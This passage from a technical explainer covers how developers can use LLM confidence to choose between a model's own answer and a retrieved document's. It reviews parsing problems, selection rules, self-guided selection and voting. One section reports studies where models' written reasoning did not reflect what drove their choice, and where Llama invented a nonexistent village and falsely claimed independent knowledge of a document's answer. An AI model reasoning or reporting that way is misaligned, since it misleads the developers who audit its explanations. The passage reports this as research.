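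Mistral-7B's results varied widely. The table shows the percentage of its replies that contained a readable number, with 500 questions per cell.

| Dataset | Plain instruction | Instruction before the question | Three worked examples | No explicit instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.2% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 98.8% |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 4.6% | 34.6% | 94.8% | 100% |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.6% | 36.6% | 86.6% | 99.4% |
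| ARC-Challenge (science) | 20.6% | 100% | 95.4% | 100% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 42.4% | 99.6% | 28.6% | 95.2% |

Averaging across the formats would have hidden the problem. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal raised the rate for the plain instruction on every dataset, but only to 32% on film reviews and 78% on science questions. Karmakar and Chatterjee limited each confidence reply to eight tokens, so a model that began with a sentence could reach the limit before giving a number. A developer can easily check whether a longer limit helps.

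Dropping the unreadable replies can bias the results. In Cacioli's test of seven small models, the program failed to read 18.8% of the replies for right answers and 10.1% of those for wrong ones. Karmakar and Chatterjee excluded any combination of model, dataset and format in which fewer than 80% of replies were readable, because the remaining replies might not be representative. Even in the combinations they kept, the five main models' average confidence on MMLU-Pro was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy.

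Filling in missing confidence values with a default is worse than leaving them empty. In the data behind *Screen Before You Interpret*, the program that read the model's replies recorded a confidence of 50 whenever it couldn't find a number. This happened in 980 of the 1,500 replies from GPT-oss-120B. Anyone looking only at the recorded values would have thought the model was often unsure, when the program had failed to read its replies.

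### Confidence and commitment

Stated confidence may not mainly measure the chance that an answer is right, even when the numbers are varied and readable. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared how well stated confidence predicts whether an answer is correct and whether the model will later keep it.

Kumaran tested four models that answered immediately and four that reasoned first, on questions ranging from short facts to expert-level exams. After a model answered a question, Kumaran asked it in a separate request to rate its confidence in that answer, and in a further request to choose whether to show the answer to a user or abstain. The confidence request did not mention this choice. For each set of ratings, Kumaran computed one AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones and another for separating the answers the model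 kept from those it withheld.

Across 46 combinations of model, dataset and prompt format, the AUROC of stated confidence was on average 0.16 higher for predicting the model's decision than for predicting whether its answer was correct. Token-probability confidence showed no reliable gap between the two. In the models that answered immediately, token-probability confidence was also better at identifying right answers, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence.

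This gap could arise even if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness. If a model withheld every answer with confidence below 70%, its confidence would predict its decisions perfectly but correctness only imperfectly. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of the stated confidence that token probability could predict. In the models that answered immediately, the remainder of the label-based ratings still predicted the models' decisions, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but not correctness (0.49). The part of token probability that these ratings could not predict did predict correctness (0.69).

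Kumaran also examined the internal activity of Gemma 4 31B just after it had answered, before it was asked to keep or withhold the answer. Using this activity, a simple classifier predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Altering the part of the activity that was linked to stated confidence but not shared with token probability changed how often the model abstained.

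*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) found that replacing a model's answer with the correct one lowered its stated confidence about as much as replacing it with a plausible wrong one. The internal components that produced the confidence rating responded to which answer the model had committed to, and hardly at all to whether that answer was correct.

Stated confidence still had some value as a guide to correctness, since the models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones in every combination of model and dataset. Reasoning models showed the same gap between the decision to answer and correctness, but the comparison with token probability is less clear for them. Stated confidence identified right answers better than token probability in four of the seven cases where Kumaran could compare them. One likely reason is that a reasoning model's uncertainty is spread across its reasoning,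 while token probability was measured on only a small part of the output.

The experiments do not show what kind of training causes the effect. They also tested only one answer per question, so they do not show whether commitment distorts the choice between several candidates. It might when one candidate is the model's own answer. Kumaran's prompt called the answer "your previous answer", and earlier experiments found that models rate answers more highly when the answers are presented as their own. Nobody has tested whether presenting every candidate as the user's proposed answer would reduce the commitment effect.

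### Testing a signal before using it

A developer can check for most of these problems with a small set of labelled questions. The test should use the same model, prompt and type of question as the final system, because results do not transfer reliably. For example, when Cacioli asked DeepSeek-R1 whether to keep or withdraw each answer, it withdrew 95% of its correct ones, yet its stated confidence percentages on MMLU had an AUROC of 0.77. Across 20 models, performance on the keep-or-withdraw test was unrelated to how well the percentages ranked MMLU answers.

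1. **Collect candidates and label them.** Use the real sources, such as memory and retrieved documents, and mark each candidate right or wrong. Only questions with at least one of each can measure WQD. With one pair per question, 200 such questions give a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. If only a third of the questions qualify, the developer will need to label about 600.

2. **Count the readable replies.** Do this separately for each source and prompt format, and never replace a missing value with a default. If the rate is below 80%, fix the prompt, the length limit or the program that reads the number before going further. Above 80%, still check whether unreadable replies are more common for right answers.

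3. **Look at the spread of values.** Find the most common value and, more importantly, count how often a right and a wrong answer to the same question have equal confidence. If 90% of the pairs tie, even perfect ranking of the rest gives a WQD of only 55%. If the selection rule uses a fixed cut-off, also check what share of right and wrong answers exceed it.

4. **Compute WQD, counting ties as half.** Estimate the margin of error by repeatedly resampling whole questions, because several pairs from one question are not independent. If the range includes 50%, the test has not shown that the signal helps.

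5. **Compare the selected answers with a simple default.** A WQD above 50% may not be enough. Suppose the document is right in 80% of the cases where exactly one of the two candidates is right. Always choosing the document is then better than choosing the more confident candidate with a WQD of 70%. For repeated samples, the default is an ordinary majority vote.

The signal is worth using only if it improves accuracy over the default on questions not used to choose the prompt or the cut-off. If it doesn't, the alternatives are another format, token probabilities or sample agreement, each of which should go through the same test.

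## Fixed rules for choosing between the model's own answer and a document's

A fixed rule for choosing between an answer from the model's memory and one from a document takes only a few lines of code. Huang and colleagues compared six such rules in 2024. Some failed because the confidence signal was poor, and others because they used the signal badly.

### The test and its score

The researchers used six sets of questions:

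- TriviaQA contains trivia questions.
- NaturalQA simulates real searches.
- PopQA ranges from famous subjects to obscure ones.
- FreshQA includes questions whose answers change over time.
- ClashEval covers facts such as drug doses and sports records.
- RedditQA contains multiple-choice questions built from Reddit posts with factual mistakes.

The test used 176 questions from RedditQA and 300 from each of the other datasets. The model answered each question twice, once with a correct document and once with a wrong one. People wrote the wrong documents in RedditQA, while most of the other wrong documents were synthetic.

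The *situated faithfulness score* is the average of two accuracies:

score = (accuracy with right documents + accuracy with wrong documents) / 2

A perfect system could answer every question when given right documents. When the documents are wrong, the right answer can only come from memory, so accuracy can't exceed m, the share of questions the model answers correctly from memory. The highest possible score, averaged equally over the two cases, is therefore (1 + m)/2.

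Averaged over the six sets, Llama-3-8B answered 47.4% of the questions correctly from memory, so its highest possible score was 73.7%. Always returning the document's answer would score at most 50%, and always answering from memory would score 47.4%. A rule is therefore useful here only if it scores above 50%.

### The six rules

Every rule starts with the same two requests. The program asks the question without a document to get the internal answer, then asks for the answer the document supports, even if that answer is wrong. It then applies one of these rules:

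1. *Internal judge:* ask the model whether its internal answer is true or false. Return the internal answer if the reply is "True", and the context answer otherwise.
2. *Context judge:* ask the model whether the document answers the question correctly. Return the context answer if the reply is "True", and the internal answer otherwise.
3. *Internal threshold:* compute the confidence of the internal answer. Return that answer if its confidence exceeds a cut-off such as 0.5, and the context answer otherwise.
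4. *Context threshold:* compute the confidence of the context answer. Return that answer if its confidence exceeds a cut-off, and the internal answer otherwise.
5. *Raw comparison:* compute the confidence of both answers and return the answer with the higher value.
6. *Percentile comparison:* collect confidence scores for both kinds of answer on a set of earlier questions. Find the percentile of each new score among earlier scores of the same kind, and return the answer with the higher percentile.

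The two judges use verbalised confidence, written as "True" or "False". The other four rules use token-probability confidence. These four could use a stated percentage instead, but Huang and colleagues did not test this. The two comparison rules come from *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), which also supplied one of the six question sets.

### One conflict under different rules

In the Sydney Harbour Bridge example, the internal answer is 1932 and the context answer is 1923. Suppose the internal answer has a confidence of 0.62, at the 80th percentile of internal scores, and the context answer has a confidence of 0.88, at only the 40th percentile of context scores.

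| Rule | Comparison | Answer returned |
|---|---|---|
| Raw comparison | 0.62 is below 0.88 | 1923 (document) |
| Percentile comparison | 80th is above 40th | 1932 (memory) |
| Internal threshold of 0.5 | 0.62 is above 0.5 | 1932 (memory) |
| Internal threshold of 0.7 | 0.62 is below 0.7 | 1923 (document) |
| Context threshold of 0.5 | 0.88 is above 0.5 | 1923 (document) |
| Context threshold of 0.9 | 0.88 is below 0.9 | 1932 (memory) |

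The two judges can also return different answers. If the model replies "True" to both prompts, the internal judge returns 1932 and the context judge returns 1923.

### How the rules did with a small model

The table shows Llama-3-8B's results in percent, averaged over the six question sets. In the first row, the model simply receives the document and the question in one prompt.

| Method | Right documents | Wrong documents | Score |
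|---|---|---|---|
| Document in the prompt, no rule | 91.8 | 10.2 | 51.0 |
| Context threshold | 80.7 | 19.4 | 50.0 |
| Context judge | 74.6 | 31.7 | 53.1 |
| Raw comparison | 85.1 | 21.8 | 53.5 |
| Internal judge | 67.0 | 41.3 | 54.1 |
| Percentile comparison | 77.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Internal threshold | 74.1 | 43.3 | 58.7 |
| Internal threshold, tuned for each set | 81.8 | 39.4 | 60.6 |

Every rule improved accuracy when the document was wrong and reduced it when the document was right. The internal threshold best balanced these gains and losses, although it doesn't take the document into account. Even after tuning, it got less than halfway from 50% to the maximum of 73.7%.

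The ranking also depends on the even mix of right and wrong documents. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, showed that a fixed rule's score changes linearly with the share of right documents, so no fixed rule is best for every mix. With the averages above, putting the document in the prompt without any rule would beat the untuned internal threshold if more than about 65% of the documents were right.

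### Why confidence in the document's answer misleads

The context threshold did worst because the confidence of a context answer barely predicts whether the answer is true. For Llama-3-8B, the AUROC on the six sets was between 0.49 and 0.58 for context confidence, where 0.5 is chance, and between 0.67 and 0.81 for internal confidence. For GPT-4o, it was 0.42 to 0.64 for context confidence and 0.72 to 0.86 for internal confidence.

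A likely reason is that the model can copy the answer from the document. If the document gives 1923 as the year the bridge opened, "1923" is easy to predict, whether or not it is correct. The probability mostly reflects how clearly the document gives an answer.

Comparing raw probabilities favours the document's answer. Wu, Wu and Zou found that the probabilities of answers given with a document were bunched near the top of the scale, while those of answers from memory were spread almost evenly. A right answer from memory will therefore often lose to a wrong one copied from the document, for example by 0.62 to 0.88.

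A document can raise a model's confidence even when the model can answer correctly without it. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) examined questions that three newer models answered correctly both with and without a relevant document. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means adding retrieved documents to a prompt.) The document significantly raised the probability of the response in seven of twelve combinations of model and question set, including all three models on TriviaQA and StrategyQA but none on Natural Questions.

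Stated percentages may have a similar weakness. According to *NOVA* (2026), models still state fairly high confidence when some of the passages they receive are false. Their average confidence also rises when distracting passages accompany the correct one, although the extra text gives them no reason to be more confident. So replacing token probabilities with stated confidence would probably not fix the context threshold.

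### Comparing percentiles instead of raw scores

The percentile comparison removes the advantage that documents get from their generally high scores. In the original test, Wu, Wu and Zou used cases where either the model's memory or the document was right. GPT-4o's accuracy was 61.5% with no rule, 69.3% with the raw comparison and 75.4% with the percentile comparison. Their measure of errors from wrongly keeping the internal answer rose from 2.1% with no rule to 8.5% with the percentile comparison. Switching to the internal answer at random until these errors reached the same level gave an accuracy of only 57.5%, so the percentiles carried useful information.

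The improvement was much less reliable in the test by Huang and colleagues. Llama-3-8B's average rose from 53.5% to 56.0%, but the gain came entirely from RedditQA, where the score rose from 58.5% to 76.4%. Its average across the other five sets fell from 52.5% to 52.0%. GPT-4o's average over all six sets fell from 73.0% to 67.3%.

Comparing percentiles can lower accuracy because it ignores how reliable each source is overall. GPT-4o answered 90.7% of the TriviaQA questions correctly from memory, so most of its internal answers are right even among the half that score below the internal median. Half the documents are wrong, yet half of the context answers score above the context median. The percentile comparison treats the two sources as equally reliable, so it often replaces a right answer from memory with a wrong one from a document. On TriviaQA questions with wrong documents, it lowered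 GPT-4o's accuracy from 75% to 49%.

The mix of documents may explain part of the difference between the two tests' results. Pham and Tran used a version of ClashEval in which 89% of the documents had been altered. Switching from the document's answer to the model's own helps more often in that version than in an even mix of altered and unaltered documents.

### Setting the cut-off

If internal confidence were perfectly calibrated, the best cut-off for the internal threshold would be 0.5, and the program should return the internal answer when its confidence is higher than that. This is because every question in this test has one right document and one wrong one, so the context answer is right about half the time. If a different share of documents were right, the best cut-off would be close to that share, as a later section explains.

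Token probabilities are not perfectly calibrated, and the error varies by type of question. When Huang and colleagues tried cut-offs from 0 to 1 with GPT-4o mini, no single cut-off was best for every question set.

A developer can tune the cut-off on questions with known answers. The program works out how often the rule would have returned a right answer at each possible cut-off and keeps the best one. Huang and colleagues did this separately for each question set, using 50 to 100 development questions with equal numbers of right and wrong documents. Tuning raised Llama-3-8B's average score from 58.7% to 60.6%. The score rose by 4.5 points on FreshQA and 4.0 on PopQA, did not change on TriviaQA, and fell by 0.6 on RedditQA, which had the fewest development questions.

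Calibrating the scores with isotonic regression lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) on all six sets but did not always improve accuracy. Isotonic regression replaces each raw score with an estimate of the actual share of right answers at that score, and never gives a higher raw score a lower estimate. On TriviaQA, the ECE halved from 0.136 to 0.068, yet the situated faithfulness score fell from 73.8% to 71.7%. The average score over the six sets was 60.8%, almost the same as with tuning alone.

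The two averages are close because tuning and recalibration do nearly the same thing. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two scores, so a cut-off of 0.5 on the recalibrated scores is equivalent to some other cut-off on the raw ones. The two methods gave identical results on three of the six sets. Recalibration can improve the cut-off but not how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones.

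The researchers also tried sample agreement as the confidence signal. It scored 55.7% with the default cut-off of 0.5, three points below token probability. Tuning the cut-off raised the score to 60.7%, which is just as good. Anyone who uses a stated percentage instead will also need to tune the cut-off, because stated percentages saturate.

*Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) seems to offer some support for a universal cut-off. Its system uses a "self-answerability" score to estimate whether the model can answer from memory. If the score is above 0.7, the system trusts the model's memory; otherwise, it examines the document. The same cut-off applied to three models with 8 to 13 billion parameters. The paper bases this finding on how often the models replaced their own answers with the document's. The models therefore behaved consistently, but 0.7 may not give the highest accuracy on every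 kind of question.

### Training the model to judge its own answers

In principle, the internal judge could reach the maximum score without a cut-off or any other information. If its judgments were always correct, the program would keep every correct internal answer and use the document for the rest.

Real judges make two kinds of error. Let m be the model's accuracy from memory, r the share of right internal answers that the judge accepts, and w the share of wrong ones that it rejects. If the model reads every document correctly, then:

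- accuracy with right documents = m + (1 − m) × w
- accuracy with wrong documents = m × r

Replacing the model's own answer with the document's affects accuracy only when exactly one of them is right. If both are right, they give the same answer, and if both are wrong, the final answer is wrong either way.

On TriviaQA, Llama-3-8B had an m of 0.70. It accepted 88% of its right answers but rejected only 37% of its wrong ones. The formulas predict accuracies of 81% and 61%, and the measured values were 79% and 62%.

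Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on three of the question sets to judge its own answers better. The table shows the percentages before and after this training.

| Question set | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 88 → 77 | 37 → 76 | 70.4 → 71.6 |
| PopQA | 88 → 57 | 47 → 89 | 54.5 → 60.7 |
| NaturalQA | 85 → 56 | 39 → 89 | 49.5 → 55.7 |
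| FreshQA | 71 → 38 | 38 → 97 | 39.9 → 52.3 |
| RedditQA | 85 → 13 | 54 → 100 | 75.6 → 51.7 |
| ClashEval | 57 → 12 | 51 → 99 | 35.0 → 50.0 |

The discussion of the results treats the first three sets as familiar to the judge and the others as new, although one passage lists RedditQA among the training sets. On RedditQA and ClashEval, the trained judge called nearly every answer wrong. This did serious harm on RedditQA, where the model had answered 77% of the questions correctly from memory.

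On ClashEval, the same behaviour raised the score by 15 points. The model knew only 19% of the answers, and the untrained judge had done little better than chance. A judge that rejects everything makes the program follow every document, which gives a score of about 50% however much the model knows. The increase therefore came from following documents more often. A developer who looked only at the score would mistake it for better judgement, but checking the two error rates separately avoids this.

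### A retest in 2026

In *Trust or Abstain?*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) retested the internal judge, the context judge and the raw comparison. They used four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and five question sets, three of them built around conflicts between memory and documents. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, in percent, for each rule and for always using the same source.

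| Question set | Always memory | Always document | Internal judge | Context judge | Raw comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA (conflicts) | 31.2 | 57.0 | 45.4 | 39.2 | 55.1 |
| ConflictQA (conflicts) | 22.7 | 46.8 | 31.9 | 31.7 | 47.0 |
| ConflictBank (conflicts) | 23.5 | 69.4 | 61.2 | 58.9 | 69.6 |
| TriviaQA | 80.8 | 57.1 | 78.8 | 75.4 | 68.8 |
| Natural Questions | 41.3 | 46.7 | 49.6 | 45.9 | 51.7 |

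The raw comparison was the best of the three rules in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. The internal judge was best in the other five, including TriviaQA for all four models, and the context judge was never best.

A rule could beat the other rules and still do little better than, or even worse than, always choosing the document's answer ("always document") or always choosing the model's own ("always memory"). On the three conflict sets, the raw comparison never beat "always document" by more than 0.7 percentage points with any model. On TriviaQA, the internal judge did worse than "always memory" with both Llama models, though it beat both defaults with the two Qwen models. On Natural Questions, the raw comparison beat both defaults with all four models, by 1 to 5 points.

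The rules also made opposite mistakes. When only the document was right on ConflictQA, Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly 93% of the time with the raw comparison and 38% with the internal judge. When only the model's memory was right, it answered correctly 35% of the time with the raw comparison and 72% with the internal judge.

Zhu and colleagues did not include the internal threshold, which had been the best rule for Llama-3-8B in 2024. It is still the most sensible fixed rule to try first with a small model, provided the developer tunes the cut-off on their own questions and checks that the rule beats both defaults.

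## Letting the model weigh the answers itself

Self-guided selection lets the model read the document and decide how much to trust it. A cut-off on the model's confidence in its own answer ignores the document, so the rule returns the same answer even if the web page that dates the Sydney Harbour Bridge to 1923 contradicts itself two paragraphs later.

### The implicit and explicit procedures

Huang and colleagues tested two versions. The implicit procedure takes a single request, which looks roughly like this:

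> Below are a question and a document. The document may be unreliable. Decide how far to trust it, then answer using that judgement and what you already know.
>
> Question: What year did the Sydney Harbour Bridge open?
>
> Document: [web page]

Three worked examples show the model that it should reply with only a short answer, so the developer sees "1932" or "1923" without any reasons. Because all three examples pair a question with a correct document, they may also encourage the model to follow the document.

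The explicit procedure starts with the same two requests as rule-based selection. These requests produce the internal answer, 1932, and the context answer, 1923. A third request supplies the question, the document and both answers, and asks the model to reason in writing. The model explains how it reached its own answer and how sure it is, checks the document against the facts it relied on, and then chooses. The last line of its response contains only the final answer.

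The third prompt labels 1932 "Your answer" and asks whether the document is deceptive. Both details may favour the internal answer, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in answers that appear to be their own.

Writing out the reasons can change the choice considerably. On TriviaQA questions with wrong documents, GPT-4o mini was right 71% of the time with the explicit procedure and 48% with the implicit one. With right documents, it was right 92% of the time with the explicit procedure and 96% with the implicit one. On some other question sets, the implicit procedure was more accurate with wrong documents. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend trying both on questions with known answers. Without such questions, they suggest the implicit procedure when computation is limited and the explicit one when someone needs to see the reasons.

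### Question before document

The implicit prompt puts the question before the document because of a pilot test with GPT-4o mini. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the document was wrong. The first column comes from the main experiment, where a plain prompt put the document first and gave no warning.

| Question set | Plain prompt | Pilot, document first | Pilot, question first |
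|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 12.3 | 33.3 | 48.0 |
| PopQA | 11.0 | 33.1 | 48.3 |
| RedditQA | 12.5 | 46.0 | 78.8 |

The question-first figures almost exactly match the implicit procedure's main results, so the pilot probably used the same prompt and changed only the order. If so, the warning raised accuracy by 21 to 34 points, and putting the question first added another 15 to 33. The order may matter because language models process text from left to right, so the document can't influence how the model processes a question that comes before it.

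The pilot did not include right documents, so it could not show whether the new order made the model too sceptical. The main results suggest any such effect was small on these sets. With right documents, the implicit procedure scored within a point of the plain prompt on TriviaQA and PopQA, and 4.5 points below it on RedditQA.

### The Richard Daley example

Huang and colleagues describe a case in which Llama-3-8B had the facts it needed but still chose the wrong answer. The question was which city had Richard Daley as mayor for 21 years. The model's internal answer was Chicago, which is correct, but the document's answer was Philadelphia.

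In the explicit procedure, the model recalled that Richard J. Daley was mayor of Chicago from 1955 to 1976 and noted that it had no specific information about a Daley serving as mayor of any other city. The document did contain such information, along with material about Philadelphia's history and landmarks. The model treated that material as a sign that the author knew the city well, and it chose Philadelphia.

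The model never subtracted 1955 from 1976. The difference is exactly 21 years, which settles the question regardless of what happened in other cities. Instead, the model relied on the document to supply the information it lacked about those cities. It also treated the document's detail as a sign of reliability, although an invented document can be as detailed as a true one.

A single example cannot show how common these mistakes are, but the overall results fit the pattern. When given wrong documents on TriviaQA, Llama-3-8B was right 65% of the time with the internal threshold but only 34% with the explicit procedure. Both methods start from the same internal answers, so the model often had the right answer and then switched to a wrong one while reasoning. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to weak reasoning. They also trained the model on examples of good and bad reasoning, which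 corrected the Daley answer. A later section covers this training.

### Choosing the most consistent of many samples

A model can also choose among its own samples. In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) usually drew eight responses, numbered them, and put them all in one prompt. They then asked the same model to pick the response most consistent with the majority. The reply is only a number, so generating it takes little compute, although the model has to process all eight responses.

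An ordinary vote needs software that can recognise matching answers. Universal Self-Consistency leaves that to the model, so it also works for free-form text. In one example, the answer was a list of names and no two samples gave the same list. The model picked the list whose names appeared most often across the samples.

The table shows accuracy in percent for two old models. In the vote on the two coding tests, programs counted as matching if they produced the same output. The last column shows the accuracy from always picking the best of the eight responses.

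| Test and model | One answer | Vote | Model chooses | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school arithmetic (PaLM 2-L) | 85.7 | 90.4 | 90.2 | 96.2 |
| MATH, competition problems (PaLM 2-L) | 30.8 | 37.9 | 37.4 | 57.2 |
| BIRD-SQL, database queries (GPT-3.5) | 42.4 | 45.6 | 45.5 | 53.3 |
| ARCADE, data science code (GPT-3.5) | 26.0 | 30.3 | 30.1 | 40.5 |
| TruthfulQA, truthfulness (PaLM 2-L) | 62.1 | n/a | 67.7 | 93.8 |

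The model's choice was almost as accurate as the vote, and it required no software to extract answers or run code. However, the prompt is about agreement rather than correctness, so the method shares the vote's main weakness. On MATH, at least one of the eight responses was right for 57% of the problems, but a right answer that appears only once among eight will rarely look like the majority answer.

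The method also relies on the model to count. When Chen and colleagues increased the number of responses from 8 to 16 on GSM8K, accuracy fell and the model's choices matched the vote less often. They suggest the model had trouble with the longer prompt and with keeping count.

To test for order effects, Chen and colleagues shuffled the responses five times. Accuracy on GSM8K averaged 89.7% and varied by only about 0.3 points. This stability does not rule out position bias. A right response is equally likely to land in any position, so a model that always picked the first response would also score about the same after every shuffle. That model would score only about 83%, the accuracy of a randomly chosen sample, so PaLM 2-L was clearly not choosing by position alone. But the test does not show how many individual choices changed with the order, and Chen and colleagues list position bias as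 a problem for future work.

Later papers mostly use the method as a baseline for their own methods, so their criticisms call for some caution. *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2024) points out that 30 responses may not fit in one prompt, whereas comparing them in pairs needs room for only two. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) objects to the delay from processing a completely new prompt, and to possible bias in the judging model. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) gives two examples, one in which the model compared arithmetic answers step by step and one in which it went straight to a conclusion about code.

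Universal Self-Consistency has another drawback for any system that uses confidence. It returns only the index of the chosen response, so a program has no measure of agreement among the samples to compare with a cut-off, as it would with an ordinary vote.

### Whether confidence drives the choice

Self-guided selection assumes that a model will act on its own confidence. Most direct evidence on this is about a simpler decision, whether to answer or abstain.

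In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) had models answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions and measured their confidence, then asked the same questions again with abstention as a fifth option. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of them. Its token-probability confidence from the first round predicted which questions it would abstain on far better than the questions' difficulty or wording did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

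To test whether confidence affects how often a model abstains, the researchers altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. They first measured how that activity differed between questions where the model strongly preferred an answer over abstaining and questions where the preference was weak. Adding this difference to the model's activity should raise its confidence, and subtracting it should lower it. The model abstained 28% of the time without any change, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

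This is good evidence that something closely tied to confidence controls the decision. It may not be the model's estimate of being right, because the researchers defined high and low confidence by comparing the best answer with the option to abstain. Part of the effect could be a direct push towards answering. The extra answers were also slightly worse, with accuracy on the questions Gemma answered falling from 59% to 54% between the two extremes.

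Stated confidence helped predict when each of the four models would abstain, even after the researchers accounted for token probability. It was worse at identifying right answers, a mismatch that Kumaran later examined in more detail. A model may therefore act on its confidence and still choose badly, because that confidence is a poor guide to correctness.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) tests something closer to a choice between two answers. A model answered a question and then received advice that contradicted its answer. It tended to keep its answer if its initial confidence was above a certain level, and otherwise readily switched. When it could not see its first answer, it switched in up to 85% of cases. This behavior resembles a confidence threshold, but it is inside the model, where a developer cannot set it.

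Other results suggest that this hidden cut-off is hard to change. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told ten models that a right answer earned one point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost up to 100 points. With a penalty of 10, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 10/11, or about 91%. The models answered almost every question whatever the penalty, and telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

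The researchers then applied the correct cut-off to the models' stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this raised all ten models' scores at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5 mini's score rose from −0.54 to −0.09, and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17. Every score was still below zero, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. The fixed rule made better use of the stated confidence than the models did, but it could not correct their overconfidence.

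These results are compatible with the Gemma experiment, because confidence can determine which questions a model declines even if the cut-off stays the same when the penalty for a mistake changes. Stating a cut-off may work better than stating a penalty. When Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to abstain below a given confidence, it abstained more often at higher cut-offs. But it followed the instruction only loosely. When the stated cut-off was 46%, it still abstained about half the time at 80% confidence. Gemma barely responded to the same prompt, so the researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best.

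### Whether the written reasoning explains the choice

The explicit procedure gives developers reasons they can read, but those reasons may not have determined the answer. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested this with 200 factual questions, half about famous subjects and half about obscure ones. Each question came with a document that gave a false answer. Eight models or model settings, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote out their reasoning, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and then answered.

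The test used two prompts for the obscure questions. One presented the document after the model's first answer, as a source the user had found. The other told the model to rely on its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. In 71 cases, a model followed the document under one prompt and rejected it under the other.

Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" from the two pieces of reasoning and measured how similar they were, with identical texts scoring 1. Reasoning that led to opposite answers scored 0.78 on average, while reasoning that led to the same answer scored 0.82. Reasoning about unrelated questions scored 0.14.

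One question asked for the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese astronomer, and the document said he was a politician. Under both prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled that Seki was an astronomer who had co-discovered a comet in 1965 and taught guitar. It rejected the document under one prompt, but under the other it suggested that another Tsutomu Seki might have been a politician and followed the document. It rated its confidence at 4 both times. As in the Daley example, the model had no evidence for the assumption it used to reconcile the document with the facts it recalled.

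The similarity scores probably exaggerate the problem. Two texts about the same person share most of their words even when their arguments differ, and a single "not" can reverse a conclusion without changing the score much. GPT-4o's reasoning did change reliably with its answer, but that finding is based on 12 pairs, and no other model had more than 13. In the five pairs that Jeripity Venkata read closely, GPT-4o cited specific facts when the prompt presented the document as a source the user had found. When the prompt told it to rely on its own knowledge, it wrote that it had no specific knowledge.

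Models also sometimes invented support for the document. When asked about The Hague, Llama 4 Maverick described a nonexistent village of that name in Nebraska. When Llama adopted a document's false answer, it also claimed to know that answer independently about 9% of the time, after allowing for errors in the software that detected such claims. A developer reading such reasoning would think the model had confirmed the document from memory.

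The confidence ratings were slightly more informative than the arguments. On obscure subjects, models with lower confidence were more likely to follow the false document, and confidence was slightly higher when the model had known the fact beforehand, though this prior knowledge explained only about 2% of the variation in confidence. For Claude, the relationship between confidence and choice varied by prompt, because Claude often followed the document with high confidence when told to rely on its own knowledge.

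### Advantages and costs

The main practical advantage of self-guided selection is that the developer has no cut-off to tune. This helps most when the questions are varied and few of them have known answers.

The model can also use the content of the evidence. Construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge began in 1923, so a capable model might recognise that the web page has confused the start of construction with the opening, and reject 1923 even if the page states it clearly. A rule that only compares 0.62 with 0.88 can't detect that mistake. The ability to use the evidence in this way probably helps explain why GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did better with self-guided selection.

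Reading the document can also sway the model. In the Daley example, irrelevant details about Philadelphia helped change the model's answer. The internal threshold uses confidence measured before the model sees the document, so even a convincing false document cannot change that measurement.

Self-guided selection is also harder to adjust. If a fixed rule gives documents too much weight, a developer can change the cut-off and calculate the effect from stored confidence scores. With self-guided selection, the developer has to reword the prompt and rerun the test. Prompt details that seem minor, such as whether the question comes first, can matter as much as a change of cut-off.

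Auditing is difficult for the same reason, but a developer can log the internal answer, the context answer and the final choice, and count how often the model wrongly rejects each source. These counts are more dependable than the model's explanations. Repeating some questions with the evidence in a different order also shows how often the choice depends on that order.

A developer can combine the two approaches. The model reads the document, reasons about both answers and gives a probability for each, and the developer uses a fixed rule to choose between them. This still lets the model weigh the content and gives the developer a number to adjust. The penalty experiments support leaving the last step to a rule, although they tested abstention and not the choice between two sources.

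## Choosing among many sampled answers by weighted vote

When one model supplies all the candidate answers, a program can count them and let confidence decide how much each one counts.

### Four voting rules

Suppose the program draws K samples, and sample i gives an answer with confidence cᵢ. It can then apply one of these rules:

- *Majority vote:* count the samples behind each answer and return the most frequent one.
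- *Highest single confidence:* return the answer from the most confident sample, however many samples disagree with it.
- *Summed confidence:* add up the confidence of the samples behind each answer and return the answer with the highest total.
- *Softmax-weighted vote:* convert each confidence into a weight, then add up the weights behind each answer.

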